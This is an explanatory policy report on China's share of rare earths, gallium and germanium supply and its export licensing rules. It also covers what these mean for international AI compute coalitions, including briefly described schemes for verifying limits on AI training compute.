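# China's Leverage in Rare Earths, Gallium, Germanium, Older Chips and Chip Assembly, and What It Means for an AI Compute Coalition

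## What is a compute coalition, and when is a supplier unavoidable?

Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI systems, and the data centres that house them. The firms that design and make these chips are mostly American, Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch. China is strong in other parts of the supply chain. It refines most of the world's rare earths, seventeen metallic elements used in small amounts in magnets, coatings and electronics. It also refines nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. It is the largest producer of germanium, a metal used in fibre optics and infrared lenses, and it makes and packages a large share of the world's older and simpler chips. Since 2023 the Chinese government has introduced export licensing for gallium, germanium and many of the rare earths. Sellers need a state permit for each controlled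 shipment, and the government has used these permits in disputes with the United States and Japan.

Several governments want to act together on compute. Whether such a group can last without China depends partly on its purpose and partly on which stages of AI chip production use Chinese inputs.

### From refined mineral to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, like the processors that Nvidia sells to data centres. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author working paper, gives market shares for nearly every step of making one, most of them for 2025.

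The processor is mostly silicon, which smelters make from quartz, and China produces 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal. China also produces 79 per cent of tungsten, which chipmakers use for tiny electrical contacts, and still higher shares of gallium and processed rare earths. Five firms, the largest of them Japanese, sell 90 per cent of the polished silicon wafers on which nearly all chips are made. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for the specialised software that engineers use to design circuits. Factories print those circuits with lithography scanners, which project patterns onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the scanners that use it. Fabrication happens overwhelmingly in Taiwan, at TSMC. Akimitsu gives Taiwan 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips, but that figure comes from a 2021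 study, and TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, so the share is probably somewhat lower now.

Accelerators use stacked, high-bandwidth memory placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States share the whole market for it. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor closely in one package. (Ordinary chip assembly, where China is strong, is much less demanding and involves cutting up finished wafers, then packaging and testing the chips.) Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then mount the accelerators in servers. Foxconn and Quanta are among the largest. The servers go into data centres, and three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 63 per cent of the cloud infrastructure market.

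Akimitsu compares these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each seller's market share, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. Four equal sellers score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 10,000, or 8,100. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, gallium 9,804 and extreme-ultraviolet scanners 10,000. Concentration therefore mostly rises from the data centre back to the raw inputs, though the scanner score treats firms as sellers and the gallium score treats countries as sellers. A country with several refiners acts as a single seller only if its government can control whom they all supply, which China's government can do through export licensing.

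### What a coalition can be for

A compute coalition is a group of states that act together on AI compute. Partial versions already exist, and the term covers groups with different purposes. A supply coalition pools orders, builds stocks and subsidises factories so that its members' data centres keep getting chips. A denial coalition agrees not to sell advanced chips, or the tools for making them, to a rival, which currently means China. A restraint coalition limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI system, or checks what others do with the compute they have.

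Restraint is the least familiar of these. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could verify compliance with a limit on training. Inspectors would first have to locate the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, manufacturers could build chips that prove their rough location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, though this works only as long as nobody extracts the secret key inside the chip. Operators would then keep a register of what their chips had done, and a verifier would re-run some of the declared work to check whether enough chip-hours remained unexplained for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. They acknowledge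 that most of the techniques need years of development and that any such regime needs some participation from the countries under inspection.

China is a seller to a supply coalition, the target of a denial coalition, and a possible signatory to a restraint coalition. It can retaliate against a denial coalition. For a restraint coalition, the compute China owns and the chips it can make matter most.

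Barnett and Scher (2025) compare two such projects in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. One is an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI, and the other is an American national project that races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for the ability to halt AI development, and they think the present course is likely to lead to human extinction. Whether or not they are right about that, a halt has to include rivals, while a national project has to stay ahead of them.

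The aims affect one another. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so a verification regime needs fewer governments to take part. They also allow that a well-defended American lead could make international agreement unnecessary for a while. On that view, denial helps restraint. But denial may also hinder restraint, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, out of inspectors' sight.

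### How dependence turns into power

The economist Albert Hirschman described the basic mechanism in 1945 in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Both sides gain from trade, so both lose when it stops, but they rarely lose equally. Suppose a small country buys 40 per cent of its imports from a large neighbour, and those purchases make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's exports. The neighbour can threaten to stop selling, and the small country will give up a good deal to prevent it. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He argued that it is stronger when the weaker partner gains more from the trade and when adjusting to its loss would be longer and more painful. The economist Barry Eichengreen credits the book with founding the field now known as geoeconomics.

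In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) tested Hirschman's claims against modern trade data. They started by observing that every sovereign state has some of this power because it controls its borders and has authority over its firms. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They also found that states build up this kind of power when relations worsen, in anticipation of disputes. These findings concern whole trading relationships, so they cannot show whether losing a single metal would stop a particular factory.

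Hirschman later thought his account was incomplete. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that the weaker country usually pays far closer attention to the relationship than the dominant one does, and so works harder to escape it. Dependence therefore tends to prompt the effort that ends it, though that effort may be too slow.

Hirschman's account involves two countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, looked at networks in which many parties connect through a few hubs. Their leading case is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. Some European and American banks set it up in the 1970s for convenience. Each bank that joined made it more useful to the next, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A government with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it,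 which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives the user over others. This is a useful correction, because a supplier can do a buyer great harm and gain nothing from it.

A state that holds a hub also needs the legal means to use it. Farrell and Newman use this point to explain why American power over finance differs from American power over the internet. American agencies could collect data from internet companies on American soil, but the United States lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut other states off. With SWIFT, which has its headquarters in Belgium, Washington could both collect data and cut states off, provided that its European allies agreed. When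 authority over the hubs is spread across several states, those states have to coordinate. The same applies to any coalition whose chips depend on Dutch scanners, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories.

This argument applies only partly to minerals. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell, such as oil, because no single point controls the market. A mineral that one country refines almost entirely is much closer to a hub than oil is. For both network hubs and minerals, a chokepoint can be defined as a step in a supply chain that one country or firm dominates and that buyers cannot replace quickly. But the lock-in differs, because a gallium buyer can switch to a new refinery on its own as soon as one opens, while a bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connections unless the other banks leave too. New gallium refineries fail to open mainly because of price. Akimitsu records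 that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared.

Farrell and Newman also expect targets to respond, either by isolating themselves or by rebuilding the network to bypass the hub. Their example is the American decision in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, which appears to have made Beijing seriously rethink its reliance on foreign chips. The same reasoning applies to China's own leverage, because each time it uses its minerals to apply pressure, it gives buyers a reason to pay for a second source.

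### Why a large share is not yet leverage

Silicon is the clearest example of a material that China dominates without being an unavoidable supplier to chipmakers. China produces 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal. Brazil and Norway together produce 6.7 per cent of the annual total of 4.6 million tonnes, or about 300,000 tonnes, while chipmakers use only some tens of thousands of tonnes of highly purified silicon. Most of the purifying for chips takes place in Germany, Japan and the United States. If China stopped selling silicon metal, makers of aluminium alloys and solar panels would suffer badly, but the chip industry could outbid them for what remained. China also processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite, but most of that goes into steelmaking and batteries, so it has little bearing on AI.

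A supplier gains little leverage by raising the price of an input that makes up a small share of a product's cost. In Akimitsu's formal account, if an input makes up a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ times 1 per cent. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add about 0.9 per cent to the chip's cost, which a maker of accelerators would hardly notice. The greater threat is that the supplier refuses to sell at any price. The small cost share also helps the buyer in a shortage, since chipmakers can pay more than almost anyone else for whatever supply is left.

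### A four-part test

Call a supplier unavoidable for a compute coalition when all of the following hold:

1. The coalition's compute needs the input.
2. Stocks and other suppliers run out before a replacement is ready.
3. The holder can withhold the input selectively and bear the cost of doing so.
4. Membership, rather than a purchase or a side deal, is what secures the input.

Establishing which inputs a coalition needs is harder than it sounds. An input may go into the accelerator, a machine that makes it, or the data centre's power and cooling equipment, and a cut-off would take effect at a different speed in each case. Akimitsu, drawing on research into supply networks, warns that measured exposure to foreign shocks understates real exposure, because links several steps upstream are easy to overlook.

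The condition about time can be checked with arithmetic. Let U be the amount that the coalition's chip industry uses in a month, A the amount that other suppliers can deliver in a month, K the stock in hand and T the number of months until a replacement is ready. The coalition runs short if K is smaller than (U − A) × T. If it uses 10 tonnes a month, gets 5 tonnes a month from elsewhere and has 60 tonnes in store, the stock lasts twelve months. If a new refinery takes twenty-four months, the coalition then spends a year at half supply. The result depends heavily on whether U counts all users of the metal or only AI chipmakers, because a government that can ration will serve the chipmakers first.

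A country's ability to withhold supply depends as much on its licence system as on its market share. It must be able to refuse one country while selling to others, and to stop those others from reselling. It must also accept lost sales, a stronger incentive for competitors, and any retaliation by the coalition through the steps of the supply chain that its members control.

Membership is the condition people most often skip, and whether a supplier needs to be a member depends on the coalition's aim. A coalition that only wants supply can buy chips made on ASML's scanners, and it matters little whether the Netherlands has joined. A coalition that wants to deny scanners to others needs the Dutch government as a member, because ordering scanners doesn't stop ASML from selling them to someone else. Minerals look more like the first case, since the coalition wants the material from China. But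 a licence covers one shipment, and the seller can decline the next. A long contract, a truce or a large enough stock may cover that risk. If none of them does, the coalition has to offer China something more lasting, such as membership. If the aim is to limit AI training, a state with its own AI laboratories and chip factories matters whether or not it refines any gallium.

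## How much of the world's rare earths, gallium and germanium does China supply?

China's share of world supply varies widely by material and by stage of processing. It mines a little over two-thirds of the world's rare earths but makes nearly all of the strong magnets that contain them. It has hardly any competitors in raw gallium but several in the purer grades that chipmakers buy. There is no reliable public figure for its share of germanium. A coalition that lost its Chinese supply would have to rely on its stocks and other countries' production.

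Most of the numbers come from two agencies that count rare earths differently. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes a yearly summary of each mineral and counts all the rare earths together. The International Energy Agency (IEA) mostly tracks the four used in magnets: neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

### Rare earths

Johnston (2026) estimates in the USGS chapter *Rare Earths* that mines worldwide produced 390,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, measured as rare-earth oxide. China produced 270,000 tonnes, or about 69 per cent, the United States 51,000, Australia 29,000 and Myanmar 22,000. The Chinese figure is less certain than it looks. It is the same as the 2024 figure, which the chapter at first labelled a production quota that excluded undocumented mining. The USGS removed the label in March but did not change the number, according to its *Revision History for U.S.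 Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026).

China also imports some ore. Johnston uses Chinese import records to measure the output of Myanmar, Thailand, Madagascar, Vietnam and Malaysia, which totals about 30,000 tonnes. With that ore included, Chinese refiners handled at least 77 per cent of what the world mined.

The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* reports that China's share of the four magnet elements was 60 per cent of mining in 2024, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of sintered magnets, which manufacturers make by pressing alloy powder and heating it until the grains fuse. The IEA ranks Myanmar second in mining these four elements, although it is fourth in total rare earth tonnage. Its clay deposits are unusually rich in dysprosium and terbium.

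China's share jumps from 60 to 91 per cent at the separation stage. Miners crush and mill the ore and concentrate the useful minerals. Refiners then dissolve the concentrate, which leaves all the rare earths mixed together in one solution. The elements are so alike chemically that no single reaction cleanly extracts one of them. Refiners instead stir the solution with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour in the periodic table, let the two liquids settle apart, and repeat the process.

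A rough calculation shows why separation takes so many steps. If each pass multiplies the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by 1.5, it takes 18 passes to get from equal amounts to more than 999 to 1, or 99.9 per cent purity. This covers only one pair of elements and ignores the neodymium left in the other liquid at each pass, which the plant has to send through again. A working refinery separates many elements and may need hundreds of tanks. It then has to turn each oxide into metal, and the metal into alloy powder, before anyone can press a magnet.

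Rare earths also occur together in the same ore. Johnston puts the 2025 price of neodymium oxide at $73 a kilogram, against $1.71 for cerium oxide and $1.00 for lanthanum oxide. Most ores contain a lot of the cheap elements, so a mine that opens for its neodymium has to sell or store the rest. Many ores also contain thorium and uranium, so the waste is often radioactive.

China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. Nearly all of the drop must have come in 2025, since the share was still 91 per cent in 2024. Johnston reports that American output of separated compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for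 emerging economies, puts China's share at 84 per cent, using the same IEA data, in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026). However, an IEA risk assessment from 2026 still lists rare earths among the materials of which China refines over 90 per cent. The 85 and over-90 per cent figures may cover different elements, and 85 per cent is the better one for magnets.

China's share of magnet production has moved in the opposite direction. China made about half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005. The IEA estimates that permanent magnets account for around 95 per cent of all rare-earth consumption by value, so they matter more than their tonnage suggests.

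### Gallium

Producers get gallium as a by-product of processing other ores, mainly bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda and let an aluminium compound settle out as the liquid cools. They reuse the liquid, so gallium builds up in it with each cycle. To recover the gallium, operators run the liquid over resin beads that capture it, wash the gallium off the beads, and plate it out with an electric current. Other plants refine this low-purity gallium much further before manufacturers use it to grow crystals of gallium arsenide or gallium nitride, which are sliced into wafers.

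Schnebele (2026), in the USGS chapter *Gallium*, estimates that China produced about 900 tonnes of primary low-purity gallium in 2025, 99 per cent of the world total. Russia produced 6 tonnes and Japan 3. Without recycled scrap, those 9 tonnes would cover less than half of the 19 tonnes that American firms reported using that year.

China also has most of the world's capacity to produce gallium. Its plants could make 1,600 tonnes a year, of which some 700 tonnes is idle. Plants elsewhere could make about 120 tonnes, and nearly all of them have stopped. *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, puts world demand below 700 tonnes a year. China's idle capacity alone could therefore meet world demand, which anyone considering investing in a gallium plant elsewhere has to take into account.

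Gallium itself isn't scarce. Australian figures in CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip* imply that the world mined about 400 million tonnes of bauxite in 2022. At 50 grams a tonne, that ore contained roughly 20,000 tonnes of gallium, more than twenty times what the world now recovers. Some would be lost in processing, but the limit on supply is clearly the number of refineries with recovery equipment.

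China's share of gallium production is smaller at the stages after raw metal. *Beyond Rare Earths* puts it at around 50 per cent for high-purity gallium and lower for gallium compounds and wafers. But refiners elsewhere depend almost entirely on Chinese feedstock. Japanese refiners use about 60 per cent primary metal from China and 40 per cent recovered scrap. Trade statistics don't show this dependence, because they list refined metal under the country that refined it, wherever the raw gallium came from. Schnebele lists Canada as the largest source of US gallium metal imports between 2021 and 2024, with 28 per cent, and Germany with 16 per cent, although neither country produced any primary gallium in those years.

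### Germanium

Germanium is also a by-product. Some zinc ores contain traces of it, which zinc smelters can collect from the residue left after they dissolve out the zinc. Some deposits of lignite, a soft brown coal, also contain germanium, which stays in the ash when a plant burns the coal. Refiners treat the residue or ash with hydrochloric acid to make germanium tetrachloride, a liquid with a low boiling point, and purify it by distillation. Makers of optical fibre use the tetrachloride directly. For lenses and wafers, refiners convert it to an oxide and then to metal.

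In *Germanium*, another USGS chapter, Tolcin (2026) calls China the leading producer but gives no percentage. Most producers do not publish their output, and Tolcin describes the available estimates as difficult to verify. The Austrian Federal Ministry of Finance's *World Mining Data 2026* (2026) also ranks China first. Published percentages are usually 60 or 68, and *From Mine to Microchip* uses both. Recycling may explain the difference, because workshops that machine germanium lenses routinely recover the shavings, and China's share depends on whether an estimate counts recycled metal.

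According to Tolcin, companies in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia and the United States also process or recycle germanium commercially. Between 2021 and 2024, Belgium supplied 41 per cent of American imports of germanium metal and oxide combined, and China supplied 23 per cent. Some of the Belgian material may have originated in China, so China's actual share could be higher.

One drawback of by-products as a second source is that their price hardly affects how much comes to market. A Tennessee mine that produced zinc ore containing germanium suspended work in November 2023 and stayed shut even as the average price of germanium metal rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. Germanium is too small a part of a zinc mine's income to determine whether the mine runs. Gallium producers are in a somewhat better position because many bauxite refineries are already operating and lack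 only the recovery equipment.

### Concentrated by geology or by investment?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which Akimitsu uses for the AI supply chain, measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares. For rare-earth mining in 2025, China's 69 per cent share contributes about 4,800 points, the American 13 per cent another 170, and all other countries together fewer than 100, for a total of roughly 5,100. A market split equally between two sellers would score 5,000. American antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

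Akimitsu scores rare-earth processing at 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 equal sellers, graphite processing at 8,649 and cobalt refining at 6,241. At the other end of the chain, the use of leading AI models is spread over a dozen providers and scores about 1,150. The rare-earth score is the square of a 90 per cent share, so it leaves out both the small contribution of other refiners and the recent fall in China's share.

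Akimitsu scores the concentration of reserves as well as output. For every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in reserves and highest in refining. Akimitsu concludes that investment created this concentration, and that industrial policy could therefore change it. The same calculation on the USGS and IEA figures for rare earths gives the scores below.

| Stage | China's share | Approximate score | Source of the shares |
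|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves, as first published in February 2026 | 52% | 3,400 | Johnston |
| Reserves, after a correction in May 2026 | 58% | 3,800 | USGS |
| Mining, 2025 | 69% | 5,100 | Johnston |
| Refining of magnet rare earths, 2025 | 85% | 7,300 | IEA |
| Refining of magnet rare earths, 2024 | 91% | 8,300 | IEA |

The pattern holds, with some qualifications. The correction in May cut Brazil's reserves from 21 million tonnes to 11 million, which alone moved the score by 400 points. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* defines reserves as mining companies' working inventory of economically extractable material, so they depend on prices and on where companies have explored, as well as on geology. Johnston has no reserve figure for Myanmar. A total for all rare earths is also a poor guide to the heavy ones. Neodymium occurs in many countries,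 while most dysprosium and terbium has come from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar, so for those two elements geology probably accounts for more of the concentration than Akimitsu's comparison suggests.

Akimitsu's conclusion is better supported for gallium. Gallium is present wherever there is bauxite, so nobody reports reserves of it, yet its concentration score is close to the maximum. Germanium is much less concentrated. China's share alone contributes around 3,600 to 4,600 points, if the estimates of 60 to 68 per cent are right.

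### Minerals inside other goods

A country that buys no gallium directly from China can still depend on Chinese gallium contained in imported goods. *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining*, by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, compares China's exports of ores, chemicals and refined metals with the mineral content of its exported intermediate goods, such as wafers, magnets and lithium-ion batteries. The amount in intermediate goods was generally larger, and counting finished goods such as electric cars widened the gap.

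Counts of raw metal can miss much of the gallium that the United States uses. The country imported about $15 million of gallium metal and about $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025, according to Schnebele. The USGS's *Gallium Statistics and Information* reports that wafers make up about 79 per cent of the gallium the country uses. *Beyond Rare Earths* estimates that American consumption could reach 200 tonnes a year, ten times the official figure, if imported wafers, magnets and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are included.

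Rhodium's finding matters most for magnets. A buyer who secures neodymium oxide from Australia still needs someone to make it into a magnet, and that is almost always a Chinese factory. For chips the finding is weaker. Rhodium names silicon wafers among the goods China dominates, but it must mean mainly wafers for solar panels, because a handful of firms, the largest of them Japanese, sell most of the polished wafers that chipmakers use. Rhodium and CSIS seem to disagree on gallium. Rhodium says China dominates the intermediate stage, while CSIS estimates that China makes less than half of compounds and wafers. Much of the difference probably comes from LEDs and magnets, which Rhodium includes in that stage. CSIS's account fits makers of radio or power chips, who can buy wafers outside China, though the gallium in them probably came from there.

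Weight is also a poor guide to how hard something is to replace. Rhodium's totals include batteries, which contain far more mineral than a shipment of wafers does. Another country can build a replacement for a missing factory, but the factory is useless without the raw material.

### How China got here

All of these positions are fairly recent. The United States was the leading producer of rare earths from the 1960s to the 1980s. BOFIT attributes China's rise to long-term, government-supported investment in the whole production chain, at home and abroad. Chinese firms have kept investing, putting roughly $120 billion into foreign mining between 2023 and 2025.

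Gallium is the best-documented case, and *Beyond Rare Earths* describes how its production shifted to China. As China became the dominant producer of aluminium, the authorities encouraged state-owned companies such as Chalco to fit gallium recovery equipment to their refineries. Output rose sharply around 2010 and prices swung widely. By 2016 Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany had all stopped producing. Volume then led to better technology. A Chinese company, Sunresin, developed a resin that recovers more gallium per cycle and lasts longer, and now makes as much as 90 per cent of the world's supply. In January 2025 the government also put the resin technology under export control.

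It is hard to say how much of this was strategy. According to CSIS, China became almost the only supplier and then recognized the leverage this gave it. Rhodium describes a more deliberate effort, in which Beijing used its control of minerals, and its ability to push prices down through subsidies and regulation, to win market share in magnets, wafers and battery materials. Both accounts could be right if the gallium monopoly began as a side effect of the aluminium boom and China later moved into magnets deliberately.

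Cost explains much of China's dominance in both cases. *From Mine to Microchip* says that Chinese germanium refiners kept costs low partly through weaker environmental and social safeguards, and that refiners elsewhere could not compete without subsidies. Foreign efforts to rely less on China may even have helped it. Rhodium argues that Japan's long effort to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths seems to have sped up its magnet makers' move to other countries, where they were free to use Chinese material.

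## How do China's export controls on these minerals work?

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) uses a licensing system to control whom the country's refiners and magnet makers can supply. The system covers rare earths, gallium and germanium as dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses. Most of the measures China has introduced since 2023 require official approval for shipments rather than banning them, so MOFCOM can tighten supply to one country or company without announcing anything.

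China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, but the detailed rules for dual-use items came only in 2024, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *China Dual-Use Export Control Regulation*. The regulation replaced separate rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related goods. MOFCOM also merged the old lists of controlled items into one. The new list and the regulation both took effect on 1 December 2024.

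### One application, from order to shipment

Suppose a German company that makes gallium arsenide wafers orders 500 kilograms of gallium from a Chinese refiner. The refiner applies for the licence, normally through MOFCOM's online platform. Under Article 21 of the *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily's English text, 2020), the refiner must submit truthful documents. MOFCOM's *Export Licence for Dual-Use Items and Technologies Application Form* has separate boxes for the consignee, who receives the goods, and the end user, who will consume them. It also has boxes for the destination, contract number, quantity and price.

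*Navigating China's export control license application*, from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, lists the documents the refiner sends with the form: identity documents for its legal representative and the staff handling the export, a copy of the contract, a technical description of the gallium, and an end-user and end-use certificate with a Chinese translation. For the certificate, the refiner needs the German company to declare who will use the gallium and for what. The Export Control Law also requires end users to promise not to change the use, or pass the goods to a third party, without China's permission. These requirements are awkward for a metal trader who buys for stock and doesn't yet know the final customer.

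Exporters now often ask for more than this. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026), a note by an American law firm, foreign companies are receiving detailed questions about their operations, markets and customers, including information they consider confidential. Where exporters include the answers in licence applications, Chinese officials learn which foreign factories use which materials and how much they buy. The panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described for banking messages would then apply to metals too.

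Raw gallium is on the control list, but a product containing gallium may or may not need a licence. In March 2025, MOFCOM published a guide with 66 questions and answers, many about minerals. CISTEC's *On the Publication of China's Guidelines for Dual-Use Export Licence Applications* (2025), a Japanese-language note from a Japanese export-control research centre, reports that products containing or made with the controlled minerals count as dual-use items in cases such as harm to China's national security or interests. The exporter has to judge whether that applies.

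MOFCOM then decides, alone or with other departments. It has up to 45 working days (nine weeks without public holidays), and a further 20 working days if the application changes. But the Trade Commissioner Service says that national security consultations have no fixed time limit and that MOFCOM refers difficult cases to the State Council for final approval. An application can therefore stay open for months even if MOFCOM meets its deadlines.

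To the buyer, a long delay looks much like a refusal. MOFCOM may reject the application outright or leave it in consultation until the buyer gives up. Sometimes the refiner never applies. Morgan Lewis warns foreign companies that Chinese suppliers may turn down sales they consider risky, which would leave the German government with no official decision to protest.

Even if a licence arrives on time, a company that uses 500 kilograms of gallium a month needs about a tonne in stock to get through its first nine-week wait. After that, it can maintain its supply by having several applications open at once, provided that MOFCOM approves gallium exports as fast as the company uses the metal.

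A general licence would avoid most of these problems. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024), a law firm guide, explains that an individual licence lapses once the export is complete, while a general licence covers repeated shipments to one or several end users for up to three years. Exporters need an internal compliance system to qualify for a general licence. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, for the benefit of American users and their suppliers worldwide. The law firm Pillsbury noted soon afterwards that MOFCOM's own announcements did not mention these licences. China was also reportedly considering a "validated end-user" system for non-military American buyers.

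A licence also covers only what the exporter declared. CISTEC's *On the Call for Comments on the Draft Revised Measures for Dual-Use Export Licences* (2025) describes draft rules that MOFCOM published in September 2025, under which a shipment would count as unlicensed if the item, destination, end user or end use differed from the licence. If the German company resold half its gallium to a Belgian firm before the gallium left port, the whole sale could count as unlicensed.

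### Gallium and germanium

MOFCOM and China's customs administration announced the first of these mineral controls on 3 July 2023, in Announcement 23, and they took effect on 1 August. Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) lists 14 controlled items, eight of gallium and six of germanium. The IEA's *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control of Items Related to Gallium* lists compounds such as gallium nitride as well as the raw metal, so a buyer can't avoid the licence requirement by ordering one of those compounds instead. The official reason was national security. Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) interprets the controls as a response to the chip controls the United States and its allies had introduced since 2022.

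The 2023 rules covered every destination. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, MOFCOM issued a measure aimed at the United States, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), usually called Announcement 46. Clause 1 prohibits the export of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. Clause 2 bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions, and imposes stricter checks on graphite.

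The notice's last paragraph extends liability to organisations and individuals in any country who pass Chinese-made dual-use items to Americans in breach of these clauses. This was aimed at a real gap, because the United States buys much of its gallium metal through Canada and Germany. The notice is less clear about a German refiner who purifies Chinese metal and sells it to an American customer, because it applies to items of Chinese origin but does not explain whether further refining changes a metal's origin.

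There is a similar gap in Hong Kong. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, notes that the 2024 regulation covers transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong but not from Hong Kong to foreign countries. Chinese exporters who ship through Hong Kong still need a licence and have to declare the end user.

Early in 2025 MOFCOM added licensing for items related to tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. Of these, tungsten matters most to chipmakers.

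### Rare earths

Rare earths came next, on 4 April 2025, as trade tensions rose over the tariffs that President Trump had just announced. MOFCOM's Announcement 18 (2025) requires a licence for seven of them: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It follows each element through several stages of processing. For samarium, the controlled items include the metal, five alloys, the oxide, compounds, samarium-cobalt magnets and sputtering targets. (A sputtering target is a block of material that a machine bombards with ions, so that atoms fly off and form a thin film on a wafer or disk.)

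Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets, are not on the list. But magnets that have to work at high temperatures usually contain some dysprosium or terbium, and those magnets need a licence. Controlling these two scarce additives lets MOFCOM restrict many of the most demanding uses of neodymium magnets, while sellers can export ordinary ones freely.

On 9 October 2025 China published six more announcements. Pillsbury suggests they may have been a response to new American restrictions, in particular a 29 September rule that extended export bans to companies at least half-owned by firms on an American blacklist. One announcement covered lithium batteries and graphite, one covered superhard materials, and the other four covered rare earths.

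Announcement 57 added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, which would bring the number of controlled rare earths to twelve of the seventeen. Of the remaining five, lanthanum and cerium are cheap and plentiful, and promethium is radioactive and hardly traded, so neodymium and praseodymium would be the only commercially important ones outside the controls.

MOFCOM's Announcement 56 (2025) covered equipment, including kilns for roasting ore, centrifugal extractors, and separation tanks with mixing chambers of between 0.5 and 14.2 cubic metres. Announcement 62 covered know-how, such as design drawings and process parameters, and restricted Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to rare-earth and magnet projects abroad. These two announcements could matter more in the long run than the controls on materials, because a shortage of tanks and engineers delays the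 opening of replacement refineries.

### The rule for goods made abroad

The sixth announcement drew the most attention because it would have required foreign companies to ask Beijing's permission to sell to one another. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), or Announcement 61, is an extraterritorial rule, meaning that it applies to goods made and traded outside the country that issued it. A foreign seller would need a Chinese licence in any of these cases:

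1. The seller exports a listed product made abroad in which controlled Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 per cent of the value.
2. The seller exports listed rare-earth items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separation, metal-making, magnet production or recycling.
3. The seller re-exports listed items that originally came from China.

Sales back to China are exempt. The listed products are magnets that contain samarium, dysprosium or terbium, parts and modules that contain such magnets, and sputtering targets made with any of the seven elements controlled in April.

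The 0.1 per cent threshold is very low, but it is measured against the value of the item shipped. If a $2,000 motor contains $3 worth of Chinese dysprosium, the dysprosium is 0.15 per cent of its value, so a German maker would have needed a Chinese licence to send the motor to the United States. In a $100,000 machine, the same dysprosium is 0.003 per cent of the value. The rule would have affected magnets and small components most, and large finished machines much less.

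Translators and lawyers disagree over the second case. Under CSET's translation, the rule covers only items that both use Chinese rare earths and were made with the listed technologies. But in the Chinese text (2025), the words for "originating in China" describe the technologies. White & Case reads it that way in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* and concludes that the origin of the rare earths doesn't matter. On this reading, which seems right, an Australian refiner that processed Australian ore with Chinese know-how would need Beijing's permission to sell to Japan.

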